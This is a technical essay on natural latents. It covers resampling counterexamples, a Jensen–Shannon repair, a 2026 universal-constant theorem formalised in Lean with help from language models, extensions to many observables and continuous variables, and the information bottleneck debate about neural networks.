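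Suppose we now resample V from Y. Since Y = 0 usually means that V is a fair coin, V′ is 1 half the time in the rare case too. The probability that X = 1, Y = 0 and the latent value is 1 rises from b to about (r+1)b/2. Someone who knows only that X = 1 would be very surprised by V′ = 1, and each such surprise amounts to roughly log₂(1/c) bits.

If b = 10c and r is fixed, then as c shrinks the errors approach

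original redundancy errors, added together: (b + c) log₂(1/c) = 11c log₂(1/c)

new redundancy error: ((r + 1)b/2) log₂(1/c) = 5(r + 1)c log₂(1/c)

Their ratio therefore approaches 5(r + 1)/11. For r = 99 this limit is about 45, but the ratio approaches it slowly. It is 4.6 when c is 10⁻⁶, 9.7 when c is 10⁻¹⁰ and 18 when c is 10⁻²⁰. Since r can be as large as we like, no constant bounds the ratio, even though the alphabets don't grow.

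### A simpler example with good mediation

V is a poor mediator in that family, with a mediation error of about 0.69 bits, whereas the bounty conjecture assumes good mediation. A simpler example rules out any constant for resampling even when all three errors are small, although Wentworth and Lorell's early numerical tests had suggested that including the mediation error would bring the constant down to about 1.

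Let V record whether there is a fire, and let X and Y be two smoke alarms. With probability m there is a fire and both alarms ring. Otherwise there is no fire: with probability m only X rings, with probability m only Y rings, and the rest of the time neither rings. An alarm that rings is right half the time, so it leaves one bit of uncertainty about the fire, which the other alarm removes. Each alarm rings with probability 2m, so each redundancy error is exactly 2m bits. The mediation error is only about 1.4m² bits.

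We now resample V from Y to get V′. When Y rings, V′ indicates a fire half the time, whether or not X is ringing. In the original distribution, a fire never occurred while X was silent, but now V′ indicates one in that case with probability m/2. Both remaining errors grow roughly in proportion to m log₂(1/m).

| m | Total error of V (bits) | Total error of V′ (bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.0040 | 0.0097 | 2.4 |
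| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0000040 | 0.000020 | 4.9 |
| 10⁻¹² | 4.0 × 10⁻¹² | 4.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 9.9 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 4.0 × 10⁻³⁰ | 9.9 × 10⁻²⁹ | 25 |

Resampling from X instead would be just as bad, because the example is symmetric. Some outcomes have zero probability, which the August proof didn't allow, but giving each a small enough positive probability barely changes the numbers.

The example does not refute the conjecture, because V was already a good deterministic latent before resampling made it worse. There is a fire exactly when both alarms ring, so the pair of alarms determines V, and V's deterministic redundancy errors are also 2m each.

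KL divergence allows this because the original redundancy error, the divergence of the true distribution P from the resampled one, is averaged under P. A combination that P almost never produces therefore adds almost nothing to that error, however often it occurs after resampling. But the errors of V′ are averaged under the resampled distribution, so the same combination can add a great deal to them.

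While looking for a way around the problem, Wentworth and Lorell proved a similar statement that is true. Let P_X be the distribution after redrawing V from X, let P_Y be the distribution after redrawing it from Y, and let P_XY be the result of redrawing it from X and then redrawing that result from Y. Then

D(P‖P_XY) ≤ D(P‖P_X) + D(P‖P_Y)

So the error from using the doubly redrawn distribution to describe the original data is at most the sum of the two original redundancy errors. The inequality holds because all three terms are averages under P, and for the same reason it does not bound the errors of V′.

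### The Jensen–Shannon repair

At the end of October, Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, proved that resampling works if a different divergence measures the errors. The Jensen–Shannon divergence of P and Q is

JS(P,Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

If we flip a fair coin to choose between P and Q and then draw one sample from the chosen distribution, JS(P,Q) is the information the sample gives about the coin flip. It is therefore symmetric and never more than 1 bit. An outcome that is rare under P but common under Q now counts toward the divergence, because the average includes draws from Q.

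The proof needs two properties of JS. Its square root is a true distance, so it obeys the triangle inequality. JS is also *jointly convex*, which means that if we average two pairs of distributions using the same weights, the divergence between the resulting distributions is at most the weighted average of the two original divergences.

As before, suppose we resample V from Y. Let P_M be the product P(v)P(x|v)P(y|v), in which V mediates perfectly. The original errors are

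ε₁ = JS(P,P_Y), ε₂ = JS(P,P_X), ε_med = JS(P,P_M)

The joint distribution of X, Y and V′ is P_Y. To find its remaining redundancy error, we redraw V′ from X, which gives a distribution P_YX, and measure the distance from P_Y to P_YX. We can get from one to the other in three steps:

1. The distance from P_Y to P is √ε₁.
2. The distance from P to P_X is √ε₂.
3. The distance from P_X to P_YX is at most √ε₁. Redrawing the latent from X turns P into P_X and P_Y into P_YX, and this redrawing is an averaging, so it cannot move the two distributions further apart than P and P_Y were.

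The new redundancy error is therefore at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)².

For mediation, the path goes from P_Y to P, then to P_M, then to the version of P_M built from V′ instead of V. The first two distances are √ε₁ and √ε_med. The last two distributions have the same joint distribution of Y and the latent, and differ only in how X depends on the latent. JS also obeys the data processing inequality, so the distance between them is at most √ε₁. The new mediation error is therefore at most (2√ε₁ + √ε_med)².

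The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives (2√a + √b)² ≤ 5(a + b), so each new error is at most five times the sum of the original errors, on any alphabet. If the original errors all equal ε, the sharper bounds give 9ε, the same constant as in the failed lemma. The constants match because both arguments use the triangle inequality on a path of three steps.

For the smoke alarms, the total JS error is about 1.25m bits before resampling and 1.10m bits afterwards, for every small m. Resampling therefore slightly reduces the latent's JS error, even though it multiplied the KL error by 25.

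### What the repair left open

The Jensen–Shannon theorem repairs only the first step of the August proof. The Pareto argument splits its condition into a function of x plus a function of y by taking logarithms of products of probabilities. Jensen–Shannon divergence has the logarithm of a sum instead, so the same algebra doesn't work. Even if it did, the bounty conjecture is about entropies and conditional mutual information, which correspond to KL divergence, not Jensen–Shannon.

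JS divergence is never more than about 0.35 times KL divergence, so if all the original KL errors are at most ε, the resampled latent's JS errors are at most about 3.1ε. However, no multiple of JS gives an upper bound on KL. Dorent and colleagues' optimal inequality gives only a lower bound on KL for a given JS. Reverse Pinsker inequalities give an upper bound only when the ratios of probabilities stay within known limits, which they don't for rare events like the fire.

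### Which divergence is right?

Wentworth and Lorell had used KL divergence by default, for example in *Natural Latents* and *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*. After Harwood and Gillen's discovery, Wentworth and Lorell thought there was a more than 80% chance that a large part of their theory had a fatal flaw, and they began to look for other measures of error.

One idea was to ignore the latent when measuring error and compare only the predictions about X and Y. This would define the error in terms of what an agent can observe. But redrawing V from X or Y never changes the joint distribution of X and Y, so every latent would have a redundancy error of zero. A commenter also worried that a latent could predict well on average but badly once an agent had learned its value.

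Some readers of Lorell's Jensen–Shannon proof defended KL divergence. One argued that a person who wishes KL divergence were symmetric is probably using the wrong tool, because it measures how much is lost by modelling a true distribution with a false one, and the two have different roles. Another replied that subjective probabilities may involve no "true" distribution at all. A third argued that if minds converge on certain abstractions because these help them compress and predict the world, the error should measure how many extra bits a mind needs when it uses an approximation, as KL divergence does. Lorell had already acknowledged that JS looked somewhat ad hoc, and left open whether to switch the whole theory to it.

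Another argument for KL is that the total KL error of a system of independent parts is the sum of the parts' errors, while the JS error can never exceed 1 bit. Suppose X and Y are identical strings of 10 random bits. A constant latent misses all 10 bits of shared information, so its mediation error is 10 bits under KL and 0.994 bits under JS. For identical strings of 100 random bits, the KL error is 100 bits, but the JS error is still about 1 bit. JS can show that a latent is nearly perfect, but for large systems it can't distinguish a latent that misses a little from one that misses almost everything.

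The rules for combining diagrams also rely on KL's chain rule. JS has no equivalent, so adopting it would have meant rebuilding the rules as well as the definitions. I think JS is therefore more useful inside proofs than as a replacement for KL.

### Evidence for the conjecture without a proof

Harwood and Gillen kept working on the original conjecture in KL terms. In November 2025, Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, pointed out that two simple deterministic latents are always available. A constant has a total error of I(X;Y), and a copy of X or Y has a total error of H(X|Y) or H(Y|X). The best deterministic latent therefore has a total error of at most

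min[I(X;Y), H(X|Y), H(Y|X)]

For the family of distributions that Harwood and Gillen tested, the numerical optimum was very close to this limit. The best deterministic latent switched from a copy to a constant as X and Y became less correlated. When they were weakly correlated, the constant was also the best stochastic latent the search found, so requiring a deterministic latent did not worsen the result.

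The gap was largest at intermediate correlations. For example, suppose V is a fair coin flip and X and Y are reports of it, each wrong 10% of the time and both wrong about 5% of the time. V has a total stochastic error of 0.27 bits. The better of the two simple latents, a copy, has an error of 0.47 bits, which is 1.74 times as large.

A reader had proposed this distribution as a possible counterexample to the bounty conjecture, because the copy's largest error is more than five times V's. The latent "both reports are heads" reduces that ratio to about 2.6. This shows why numerical counterexamples are hard to establish, because the conjecture requires only that some Γ works, and ruling out a few natural choices isn't enough.

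By January 2026, Harwood and Gillen had an almost complete proof for pairs of fair bits, where the ratio of the best total errors peaks at about 1.82. Their searches over other binary distributions found no larger ratio. For observables with three values each, the largest reliable ratios were around 1.79, but the optimiser got stuck on suboptimal latents more often as alphabets grew. These results are decent evidence of a constant bound for small alphabets, but much weaker evidence that one constant holds for alphabets of every size.

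The plan was to prove the general case by showing that every stochastic latent has an error of at least some fixed fraction of min[I(X;Y), H(X|Y), H(Y|X)]. One of the simple latents would then always be good enough. A reader found an example that rules this out. Let X and Y be strings of 2k random bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are independent. The shared half is a natural latent with zero error, yet I(X;Y), H(X|Y) and H(Y|X) are all k bits. A proof for all alphabets therefore had to handle latents that copy part of an observable and discard the rest, and nobody had such a proof until August 2026.

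## The 2026 theorem with a universal constant

The worst ratio Harwood and Gillen found in their searches was about 1.82, for a pair of fair bits. This case is simple enough to show where a deterministic latent's extra error comes from.

### Splitting the cells of a table

Let T(V) be the total stochastic error of a latent V:

T(V) = I(X;Y|V) + I(V;X|Y) + I(V;Y|X)

If Γ is a function of X and Y, then H(Γ|X,Y) = 0, so H(Γ|X) = I(Γ;Y|X) and H(Γ|Y) = I(Γ;X|Y). Its deterministic errors therefore equal its stochastic errors, and T(Γ) is the total of either set. This lets us use T to compare deterministic and stochastic latents.

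The joint distribution can be written as a table with a row for each value of X and a column for each value of Y. A function of X and Y assigns each whole cell to a group, while a stochastic latent can also split a cell's probability between groups. The conjecture was that splitting cells never reduces T by more than a fixed factor.

For two fair bits X and Y, Harwood and Gillen found the form of the best split numerically. If the bits disagree at least a quarter of the time, splitting doesn't help, and the best latent V is a constant. If they disagree less often, the best V is a bit that usually matches X and Y when they agree and is a fair coin toss when they don't. The table gives the smallest total errors for each kind of latent.

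| How often X and Y disagree | Best deterministic latent (bits) | Best stochastic latent (bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.286 (copy of X) | 0.198 | 1.44 |
| 11% | 0.500 (copy or constant) | 0.275 | 1.82 |
| 20% | 0.278 (constant) | 0.252 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 0.189 (constant) | 0.189 | 1 |

The ratio peaks where the copy and the constant are equally good. At that point, when the two bits agree, V matches them about 95% of the time. V behaves much like a hidden coin flip that X and Y each record with occasional errors, and no grouping of whole cells can reproduce it.

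The ratio of 1.79 for observables with three values each is too low. The true maximum must be at least 1.82, because any 2×2 table becomes a 3×3 table if we add an empty row and column. The search therefore missed some of the worst cases. The computed ratio is too large if the optimiser misses the best deterministic latent, and too small if it misses the best stochastic one.

Checking every deterministic latent avoids half of this problem, but is practical only for small tables. There are 15 ways to group the cells of a 2×2 table, 21,147 for a 3×3 table, and about 10 billion for a 4×4 table.

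Larger alphabets also need better latents than constants and copies. For the strings of 2k random bits that share only their first half, a Γ that copies the first j bits of X has a total error of |k − j| bits. A general proof needs a way to choose how much of X to copy, even in distributions where the shared part may be much harder to separate from the rest.

Harwood and Gillen also tried treating a stochastic latent as a random mixture of deterministic ones. KL divergence is convex, which means that the redundancy error of a mixture is at most the average of the errors of its parts. But they needed the opposite, a limit on how much mixing can help. The "reverse" inequalities they tried gave results of the form

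stochastic error ≥ k × deterministic error − c

where k and c are positive constants. This is useless when the stochastic error is much smaller than c.

### What the theorem guarantees

Lorell posted the theorem on 11 August 2026. There is a number C such that, for every joint distribution of two observables with finitely many values, some function Γ of X and Y satisfies

I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C × [I(X;Y|V) + I(V;X|Y) + I(V;Y|X)]

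for every latent V. The same C works for every alphabet size. The latent V can have any number of values and any amount of private noise, and the same Γ works for every V.

The original bounty was for a bound on the largest of the three errors. Lorell's theorem bounds their sum, which is equivalent up to a factor of three. If each error of V is at most ε, their sum is at most 3ε, so each error of Γ is at most 3Cε.

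The theorem fills the gap in Wentworth and Lorell's translation result, which worked best for deterministic latents. Suppose Alice has a stochastic natural latent V with total error ε. She can now replace it with Γ, and if Bob's latent Λ is any mediator between the same observables,

H(Γ|Λ) ≤ I(X;Y|Λ) + Cε

so Bob can work out Γ from Λ with little uncertainty. Alice loses little by the replacement. Since V is itself a mediator, it determines Γ to within (C + 1)ε bits. In the other direction, V reveals at most (C + 1)ε bits about the observables that Γ does not. The two latents therefore contain nearly the same information about X and Y, and Γ leaves out nearly all of V's private noise.

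### A proof written by language models

Lorell spent about a month trying out ways to use leading language models in mathematical research. The models wrote the theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a small program called the *kernel* checks every step. Lorell chose not to publish a prose version, joking that the proof was unfit for human company, and had not closely studied how it works.

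Another researcher had tried something similar with Anthropic's Claude Fable. After about two weeks of occasional prompting, the model produced an argument with a similarly large constant. The researcher did not trust the argument and asked for a Lean version. Over the next week, the model repeatedly found and repaired flaws while predicting that it needed only a few more sessions. The researcher then gave up. Without a formal proof, it was hard to tell how much of the argument was sound.

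A formal proof still has to prove the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide from a blog about formal mathematics, illustrates this with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. This version states that, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful, although it would reject any proof of it. Xena also found that for about 38 of the 290 results OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, the code did not state the paper's main theorem.

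The natural latents statement could be checked against a version written independently of Lorell's. Another person had written the conjecture in Lean, without using AI, before Lorell's post. A short piece of connecting code turned Lorell's proof into a proof of that version too.

The same person checked the result with *comparator*, a tool designed to catch proofs that exploit loopholes in ordinary checking. It starts from a trusted file containing the statement. According to Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, a proof is accepted only if it proves exactly that statement, uses no axioms outside a permitted list, and passes the kernel's check. The tool can also run a second kernel, so a false proof would have to pass both.

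### From 1771 to 96

Lorell's first proof gave C = 1771, far above the 9 in the failed 2025 proof. Lorell's priorities were to lower the constant to between 2 and 5 and find a simpler proof.

Claude Fable soon reduced the constant to 698. A reader's AI model rebuilt that proof from a clean copy and confirmed that it used only Lean's three standard axioms. A later Lean proof reduced the constant to 96.

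With C = 96, the theorem is informative only if some stochastic latent has a total error below about 1% of I(X;Y), because otherwise a constant latent already satisfies the bound. For the fair bits that disagree 11% of the time, the theorem's bound on Γ's error is 26 bits, while the copy has an error of 0.5 bits. If the best constant is about 2, as the numerical evidence suggests, the theorem would be informative for stochastic latents with errors of up to about half of I(X;Y).

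The best constant cannot be much smaller than 2. In Lorell's tests, the worst ratio was repeatedly about 1.838, slightly above Harwood and Gillen's 1.82, and Lorell thought 1.838 was probably the true value. Another contributor then showed that C must be at least 1.948.

Proving a lower bound on C is much easier than proving an upper bound, because an upper bound must hold for every table of every size. A lower bound requires only one table, one stochastic latent with a small error, and a check that every grouping of the table's cells has a much larger error.

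A smaller constant would matter for understanding as well as applications. Lorell expects a nearly optimal proof to explain more about the structure of the problem, because a proof that gives a constant hundreds of times larger than necessary can rely on steps that have little to do with why the theorem is true.

### Where maximal correlation comes in

The proof with the constant 698 combines maximal correlation with Hölder's inequality. Maximal correlation is the highest correlation possible between a number computed from X alone and a number computed from Y alone. Hölder's inequality is a standard bound on the average of a product.

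Maximal correlation is closely related to the conditions on natural latents. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) notes that the maximal correlation between X and Y given a latent is zero exactly when the latent mediates perfectly. It also describes a quantity that depends on how much conditional correlation we allow. As this limit falls from 1 to 0, the quantity moves from Gács and Körner's common information, which is perfectly redundant, to Wyner's, which mediates perfectly.

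A short calculation shows how maximal correlation can constrain a latent without involving alphabet size. It is only an illustration, and the full proof needs much more. Let V be a latent with the values 0 and 1, and define

f(x) = P(V = 1 | X = x), g(y) = P(V = 1 | Y = y)

1. If V has small redundancy errors, learning Y after X hardly changes the probability that V = 1, and likewise for learning X after Y. So f(X) and g(Y) must usually be close. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of (f(X) − g(Y))² is at most 0.69R, where R is the sum of the two redundancy errors in bits.
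2. The functions f and g score X and Y separately, so their correlation is at most the maximal correlation ρ. They also have the same mean. The average of (f(X) − g(Y))² is therefore at least (1 − ρ)(Var f + Var g).

Together these give

Var f + Var g ≤ 0.69R / (1 − ρ)

For example, if ρ is 0.5 and R is 0.001 bits, then observing X typically changes the probability that V = 1 by less than 0.04. So when ρ is well below 1, a redundant latent can hardly depend on the observables, which suggests using a constant. When ρ is close to 1, some score of X nearly matches some score of Y. We might then split the table into groups by that score and repeat the process within each group.

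Rare events are the main obstacle to turning this into a proof. A change of 0.04 is small if V = 1 half the time, but enormous if V = 1 only once in a million. Converting the variance into bits introduces a factor of about 1/P(V = 1), the same kind of factor that appears in reverse Pinsker inequalities. A proof with a universal constant has to avoid that factor.

### Why the theorem adds the errors together

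One reader objected to the sum in the theorem and wanted to keep mediation and redundancy separate. The reader hoped that Γ could mediate at least as well as V, with redundancy errors at most a constant times V's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample.

Let X be a fair coin and let Y be Ann's report of it, which is wrong one time in ten. The two share 0.531 bits, and Y leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about X. Let V reveal X with probability λ and otherwise be blank. Its errors are

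I(X;Y|V) = (1 − λ) × 0.531

I(V;X|Y) = λ × 0.469

I(V;Y|X) = 0

With λ = 0.01, the mediation error is 0.526 bits and the redundancy error is 0.0047 bits. A constant latent has a mediation error of 0.531 bits, just above the limit of 0.526, so Γ must distinguish between at least two cells of the table.

Any such distinction is expensive. The four cells form a ring, in which neighbouring cells share a row or a column:

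(0,0) – (0,1) – (1,1) – (1,0) – (0,0)

If Γ has different values in two neighbouring cells, that row or column adds half of 0.469 bits to the redundancy errors. A label that changes around the ring must change at least twice to return to its starting value, so the redundancy errors of Γ add up to at least 0.469 bits. A copy of X achieves this minimum, which is 100 times V's redundancy error. In general the ratio is 1/λ, which grows without limit as λ shrinks. Large alphabets don't cause this growth, since all the variables have at most three values.

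The example works because V is a random mixture of two deterministic latents, the constant and the copy. Varying λ gives any trade-off between their errors, while a deterministic latent must be either the constant or the copy.

Adding the errors removes the problem. V has a total error of (1 − λ) × 0.531 + λ × 0.469 bits, which lies between the totals for the constant and the copy, so at least one of these simple latents has a total error no larger than V's.

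A weaker version, in which Γ's mediation error is at most a fixed multiple of V's, could still be true. If the multiple is two, the constant qualifies in Ann's example whenever λ is at most 1/2, and for any larger λ the copy has less than twice V's redundancy error. If this version held for all distributions, it would be more useful than the present theorem for latents that mediate very well but are only moderately redundant. For a V with a mediation error of 0.001 bits and redundancy errors that add up to 0.1 bits, the present theorem only guarantees that Γ's mediation error is at most 9.7 bits.

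### More than two observables

Another contributor extended the theorem to any number of observables X₁, …, Xₙ, with a Lean proof written mainly by OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The mediation error becomes

Σ H(Xᵢ|V) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ|V)

which is zero when the observables are all independent given V. The constant depends on n but not on alphabet size.

The contributor set out to cover *strong* redundancy, in which each observable alone is enough to determine the latent. The first proof instead covered *weak* redundancy, in which any n − 1 of the observables are enough. The bias of a die is weakly but not strongly redundant over 1,000 rolls. A later version covered both cases and everything between them, including latents that can be determined from any half of the observables.

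Because the constant depends on n, Wentworth and Lorell's advice to combine many small observables into a few large ones still makes sense. With two groups of 500 rolls, the constant is 96, even though each group has 6⁵⁰⁰ possible outcomes.

### Finding Γ

The three errors of a stochastic natural latent are small when each of X, Y and V mediates between the other two. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, the 2025 post with the failed proof, Wentworth and Lorell hoped to apply the theorem by searching datasets for such triples of variables and then computing the deterministic latent that each triple implies.

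The 2026 theorem guarantees that this latent exists but doesn't give a practical way to compute it. In principle, we could try every grouping of the cells, but the table for two 1,000-token passages has 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ cells, too many even to list. Lorell has said a constructive proof would be very welcome.

A closely related problem, finding the smallest total error among latents that mediate perfectly, is hard even for tables that fit in a computer. This error equals Wyner's common information minus I(X;Y). *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to Compute* (2026) proves that no efficient algorithm can compute Wyner's common information for every table unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The same holds for the *common entropy*, the smallest entropy of a latent that mediates perfectly. These results do not rule out an efficient method for finding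 a Γ within a constant factor of the best, which would be enough for most purposes.

One proposal from before the theorem starts with a known stochastic latent V. The total error depends on only three properties of a latent, apart from the information that X and Y share:

T(V) = I(X;Y) + 3I(V;X,Y) − 2I(V;X) − 2I(V;Y)

If a function Γ contains as much information as V about X, about Y and about the pair, it has the same total error as V. The proposal is to fix the entropy of Γ at I(V;X,Y) and choose the function most informative about X and Y separately. An exact match is not always possible, because for the fair bits that disagree 11% of the time, every function has at least 1.82 times V's error. The method might still find good approximations, but nobody has shown that its error stays within a constant factor.

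### Is there always a largest redundant variable?

In May 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered a bounty for a stronger conjecture that would imply the theorem. A latent is an *ε-redund* if both of its stochastic redundancy errors are at most ε. They asked whether there is always a single latent Ω that contains everything any ε-redund reveals about X and Y, to within Cε. Ω must also be a Cε-redund itself, and X and Y together must determine it to within Cε.

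In the exact case, Ω is the label that defines Gács and Körner's common information. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* describes an approximate version that allows a small uncertainty about the label given one observable. This version measures how much information one nearly redundant variable can contain, but Wentworth and Lorell wanted a nearly redundant variable that contains the information in all the others. They hoped to use such a variable to compute natural latents and to build a new version of the Telephone Theorem.

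The conjecture is false for every constant C. A reader suggested a counterexample made from many independent noisy bits, but could not rule out a latent that kept nearly all the shared information with very little redundancy error. The variance bound above rules out such a latent.

Let X be a million fair bits, and let Y be a copy in which each bit is independently wrong with probability 1/1000. Each bit of X is an ε-redund with ε = 0.0114 bits, the uncertainty that remains about it given Y. Now suppose some Ω leaves at most 0.2 bits (about 17ε) of uncertainty about each bit of X.

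1. Someone who sees Ω can guess any chosen bit of X correctly at least 90% of the time. Let V be this guess.
2. Since V is so accurate, f and g have variances of almost 0.16 or more. For each pair of bits, 1 − ρ is 0.002. The bound therefore implies that Ω has redundancy errors of at least 0.0009 bits for that pair.
3. Because the pairs are independent, the redundancy errors of Ω for the whole system are at least the sum over all pairs, or about 900 bits.

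As we add pairs, this error grows without limit while ε stays the same. For a larger C, we can make the copying mistakes rarer so that Cε is still at most 0.2 bits. So no universal constant works, and neither does any other bound that depends only on ε and goes to zero as ε does.

The example doesn't conflict with Lorell's theorem, because these observables have no natural latent with a small total error. When observables do have such a latent, it is close to a largest redund.

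The failure also looks less serious when we compare errors with the amount of information involved. A copy of X contains every single-bit redund, and its redundancy error of about 11,400 bits is 1.1% of its million bits, the same proportion as for each bit separately. The reader who suggested the example proposed judging a redund by the fraction of its information that is shared, not by a fixed number of bits. Whether a largest redund always exists under such a definition is an open question.

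## From finite to continuous variables

Lorell's theorem applies to observables with finitely many values. Physicists and machine learning researchers usually use real numbers for temperatures, positions and the activity of artificial neurons, and some proofs about natural latents fail for real-valued variables.

### Entropy in metres and kilometres

The continuous version of entropy is *differential entropy*, which uses a probability density p(x) in place of probabilities:

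h(X) = ∫ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)) dx

A density can be greater than 1, so differential entropy can be negative. If a length is equally likely to be anything from 0 to half a metre, its density is 2 per metre and its differential entropy is −1 bit. In millimetres, the same length has a density of 1/500 per millimetre and a differential entropy of 8.97 bits.

This breaks any proof that drops an entropy because it cannot be negative. Mediator Determines Redund, the main theorem of Wentworth and Lorell, is an example. With differential entropies, it would read

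h(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X;Y|Λ) + h(Λ′|X) + h(Λ′|Y)

Suppose Λ is a constant, X and Y are independent coin tosses, and Λ′ is an unrelated length, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 metre. The inequality holds in metres, where every term is zero, but fails in kilometres, where each of the three entropies is −9.97 bits and the inequality becomes −9.97 ≤ −19.93. An inequality with one differential entropy on the left and two on the right can't be true in all units.

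Ordinary entropy doesn't depend on units, but for a continuous variable it is infinite. If we round X to cells of a small width w, the result has an entropy of about

h(X) + log₂(1/w)

A standard normal variable (mean 0, variance 1) has a differential entropy of 2.05 bits. Its entropy is 5.37 bits when it is rounded to the nearest 0.1, and 12.01 bits when it is rounded to the nearest 0.001. Each further halving of the rounding interval adds one bit.

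This is why an exact temperature, like the exact bias of Carol's coin, has infinite deterministic redundancy errors and cannot be a deterministic natural latent until we round it. A commenter on *$500 Bounty Problem*, Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 call for a proof, suggested keeping only a latent's first bit, because the later bits are mostly noise.

Mutual information and KL divergence have neither problem. KL divergence depends on the ratio of two densities, in which the units cancel. Mutual information can be defined without densities, and *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) takes such a definition from a standard textbook. We divide the values of X into finitely many cells, do the same for Y, and compute the mutual information between the two cell labels. I(X;Y) is the least upper bound of this quantity over all such divisions.

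The three stochastic errors are conditional mutual informations, so they are still defined for real-valued observables and latents. The deterministic errors are also defined if Γ has finitely many values, even when X and Y do not. Mediator Determines Redund then holds as before, because its proof uses only entropies of the redund.

### Infinite information in neural networks

Mutual information between continuous variables can be infinite. Let X be a random number between 0 and 1, and let T be any continuous, strictly increasing function of X. If we divide X into n equally likely cells and T into the matching cells, each cell label determines the other, so the labels share log₂ n bits. Since n can be as large as we like, I(X;T) is infinite.

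This infinity was central to a dispute about neural networks that began in 2017. Naftali Tishby and co-workers had proposed the *information bottleneck* theory, which says that a good representation keeps as little information as possible about the network's input while remaining useful for predicting the right answer. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested the theory in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) by tracking I(X;T) during training, where X is the input and T is the activity of a layer. Their networks learned a yes-or-no classification of 4,096 equally likely input patterns.

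Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that the layers gained information about the right answer in a short first phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer second phase. They believed that this compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning.

To compute I(X;T), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) sorted each neuron's output, which lay between −1 and 1, into 30 equal bins. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, objected that the networks contained no bins. Without bins or added noise, I(X;T) would generally be infinite for a continuous input, so the plotted curves largely reflected the method used to make it finite.

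Saxe and colleagues illustrated this with a single neuron that computes tanh(wX), where X is a standard normal input and w is a weight. The tanh function flattens near −1 and 1. When w is about 0.9, the outputs are spread almost evenly over the 30 bins, and the binned information is close to its maximum of log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits. As w grows, nearly all outputs move into the first and last bins, and the binned information falls towards 1 bit. The exact output still determines X for every nonzero w, so the apparent compression comes from the binning.

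When they repeated the original experiment with ReLU neurons, whose output has no upper limit, the compression phase disappeared from the hidden layers. They also found that some networks generalised without compressing, while others compressed but didn't generalise well. Their linear networks show the problem with units recurring in another form. Two networks can compute exactly the same function but have different amounts of binned information, for example because one layer's outputs are twice as large and the next layer's weights are half as large.

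Amjad and Geiger (2018) proved a general version of the objection in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*. If part of the input's distribution has a continuous density and the neurons use an activation function such as tanh, then I(X;T) is infinite for almost every choice of weights. The theorem does not cover ReLU, which sends all negative numbers to zero and can therefore produce a discrete output. When the input has finitely many values, I(X;T) is finite but changes only when two inputs start or stop having exactly the same representation, so it provides no useful gradient for training.

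The original experiment used a finite set of 4,096 input patterns. For almost all weights, a tanh network gives each pattern a different representation, so the true I(X;T) is 12 bits throughout training. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) showed in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the binned estimates approach this constant as the bins shrink. With wider bins, the estimates rise and fall during training by amounts that depend on the bin width.

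Goldfeld and colleagues also explained that binning had measured clustering. During training, inputs with the same answer often move close together in a layer, so more of them fall into the same bin. This is a real change in the network, but it is a change in distances, which mutual information does not depend on.

They made the information finite by adding random noise to each neuron as the network ran. A network for recognising handwritten digits made about 50 errors both without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.1, but 2,200 errors with 0.5. Compression did occur in some noisy networks, as clusters tightened until the noise blurred their members together. However, they also trained a version of the original network to avoid this clustering, and it generalised slightly better. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) attributes both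 the infinite and the constant values to a deterministic network's ability to store information in arbitrarily fine variations of its activity.

I think the critics were clearly right about the measurements. Whether compression helps generalisation is a separate question, and later work has tested it in networks where the information is finite by construction. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) used networks with quantised activations, where each neuron can output only a fixed set of values. On the original task, hidden layers compressed with tanh but not with ReLU.

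In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) trained 375 networks whose analysed neurons could output only 0 or 1. Most of their experiments showed compression of at least 25% from the peak. But whether the layers with less information belonged to the more accurate or less accurate networks depended on the task and the architecture. One reason, they suggest, is that a layer can lose information either by discarding irrelevant detail or by failing to learn the task.

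*Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) covers the subject with the same caution. A finite value in such a plot generally requires an extra choice, such as a bin width or noise level.

### Language models and 16-bit numbers

There are only finitely many passages up to a given length, so a language model's input is a finite variable. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that a standard transformer language model almost surely gives every passage a different internal state at its last token. The proof treats the weights as real numbers with random starting values. Two given passages get the same state only on a set of weights with zero volume, and no finite number of ordinary training steps moves the weights into that set. In billions of comparisons on six language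 models, they found no two passages with the same state.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the result from internal states to the model's output probabilities. So the information about the passage in either the internal states or the output probabilities equals the passage's entropy, both before and after training.

This makes the exact state a poor natural latent. Suppose X and Y are two passages on the same topic, and T is the model's state after it reads X. Since T identifies X, it mediates perfectly between X and Y, but its redundancy error is H(X|Y), which could be thousands of bits for a long passage. If the state contains an abstraction, such as the topic, we have to look for it in a coarser description of T, such as which region of state space it lies in.

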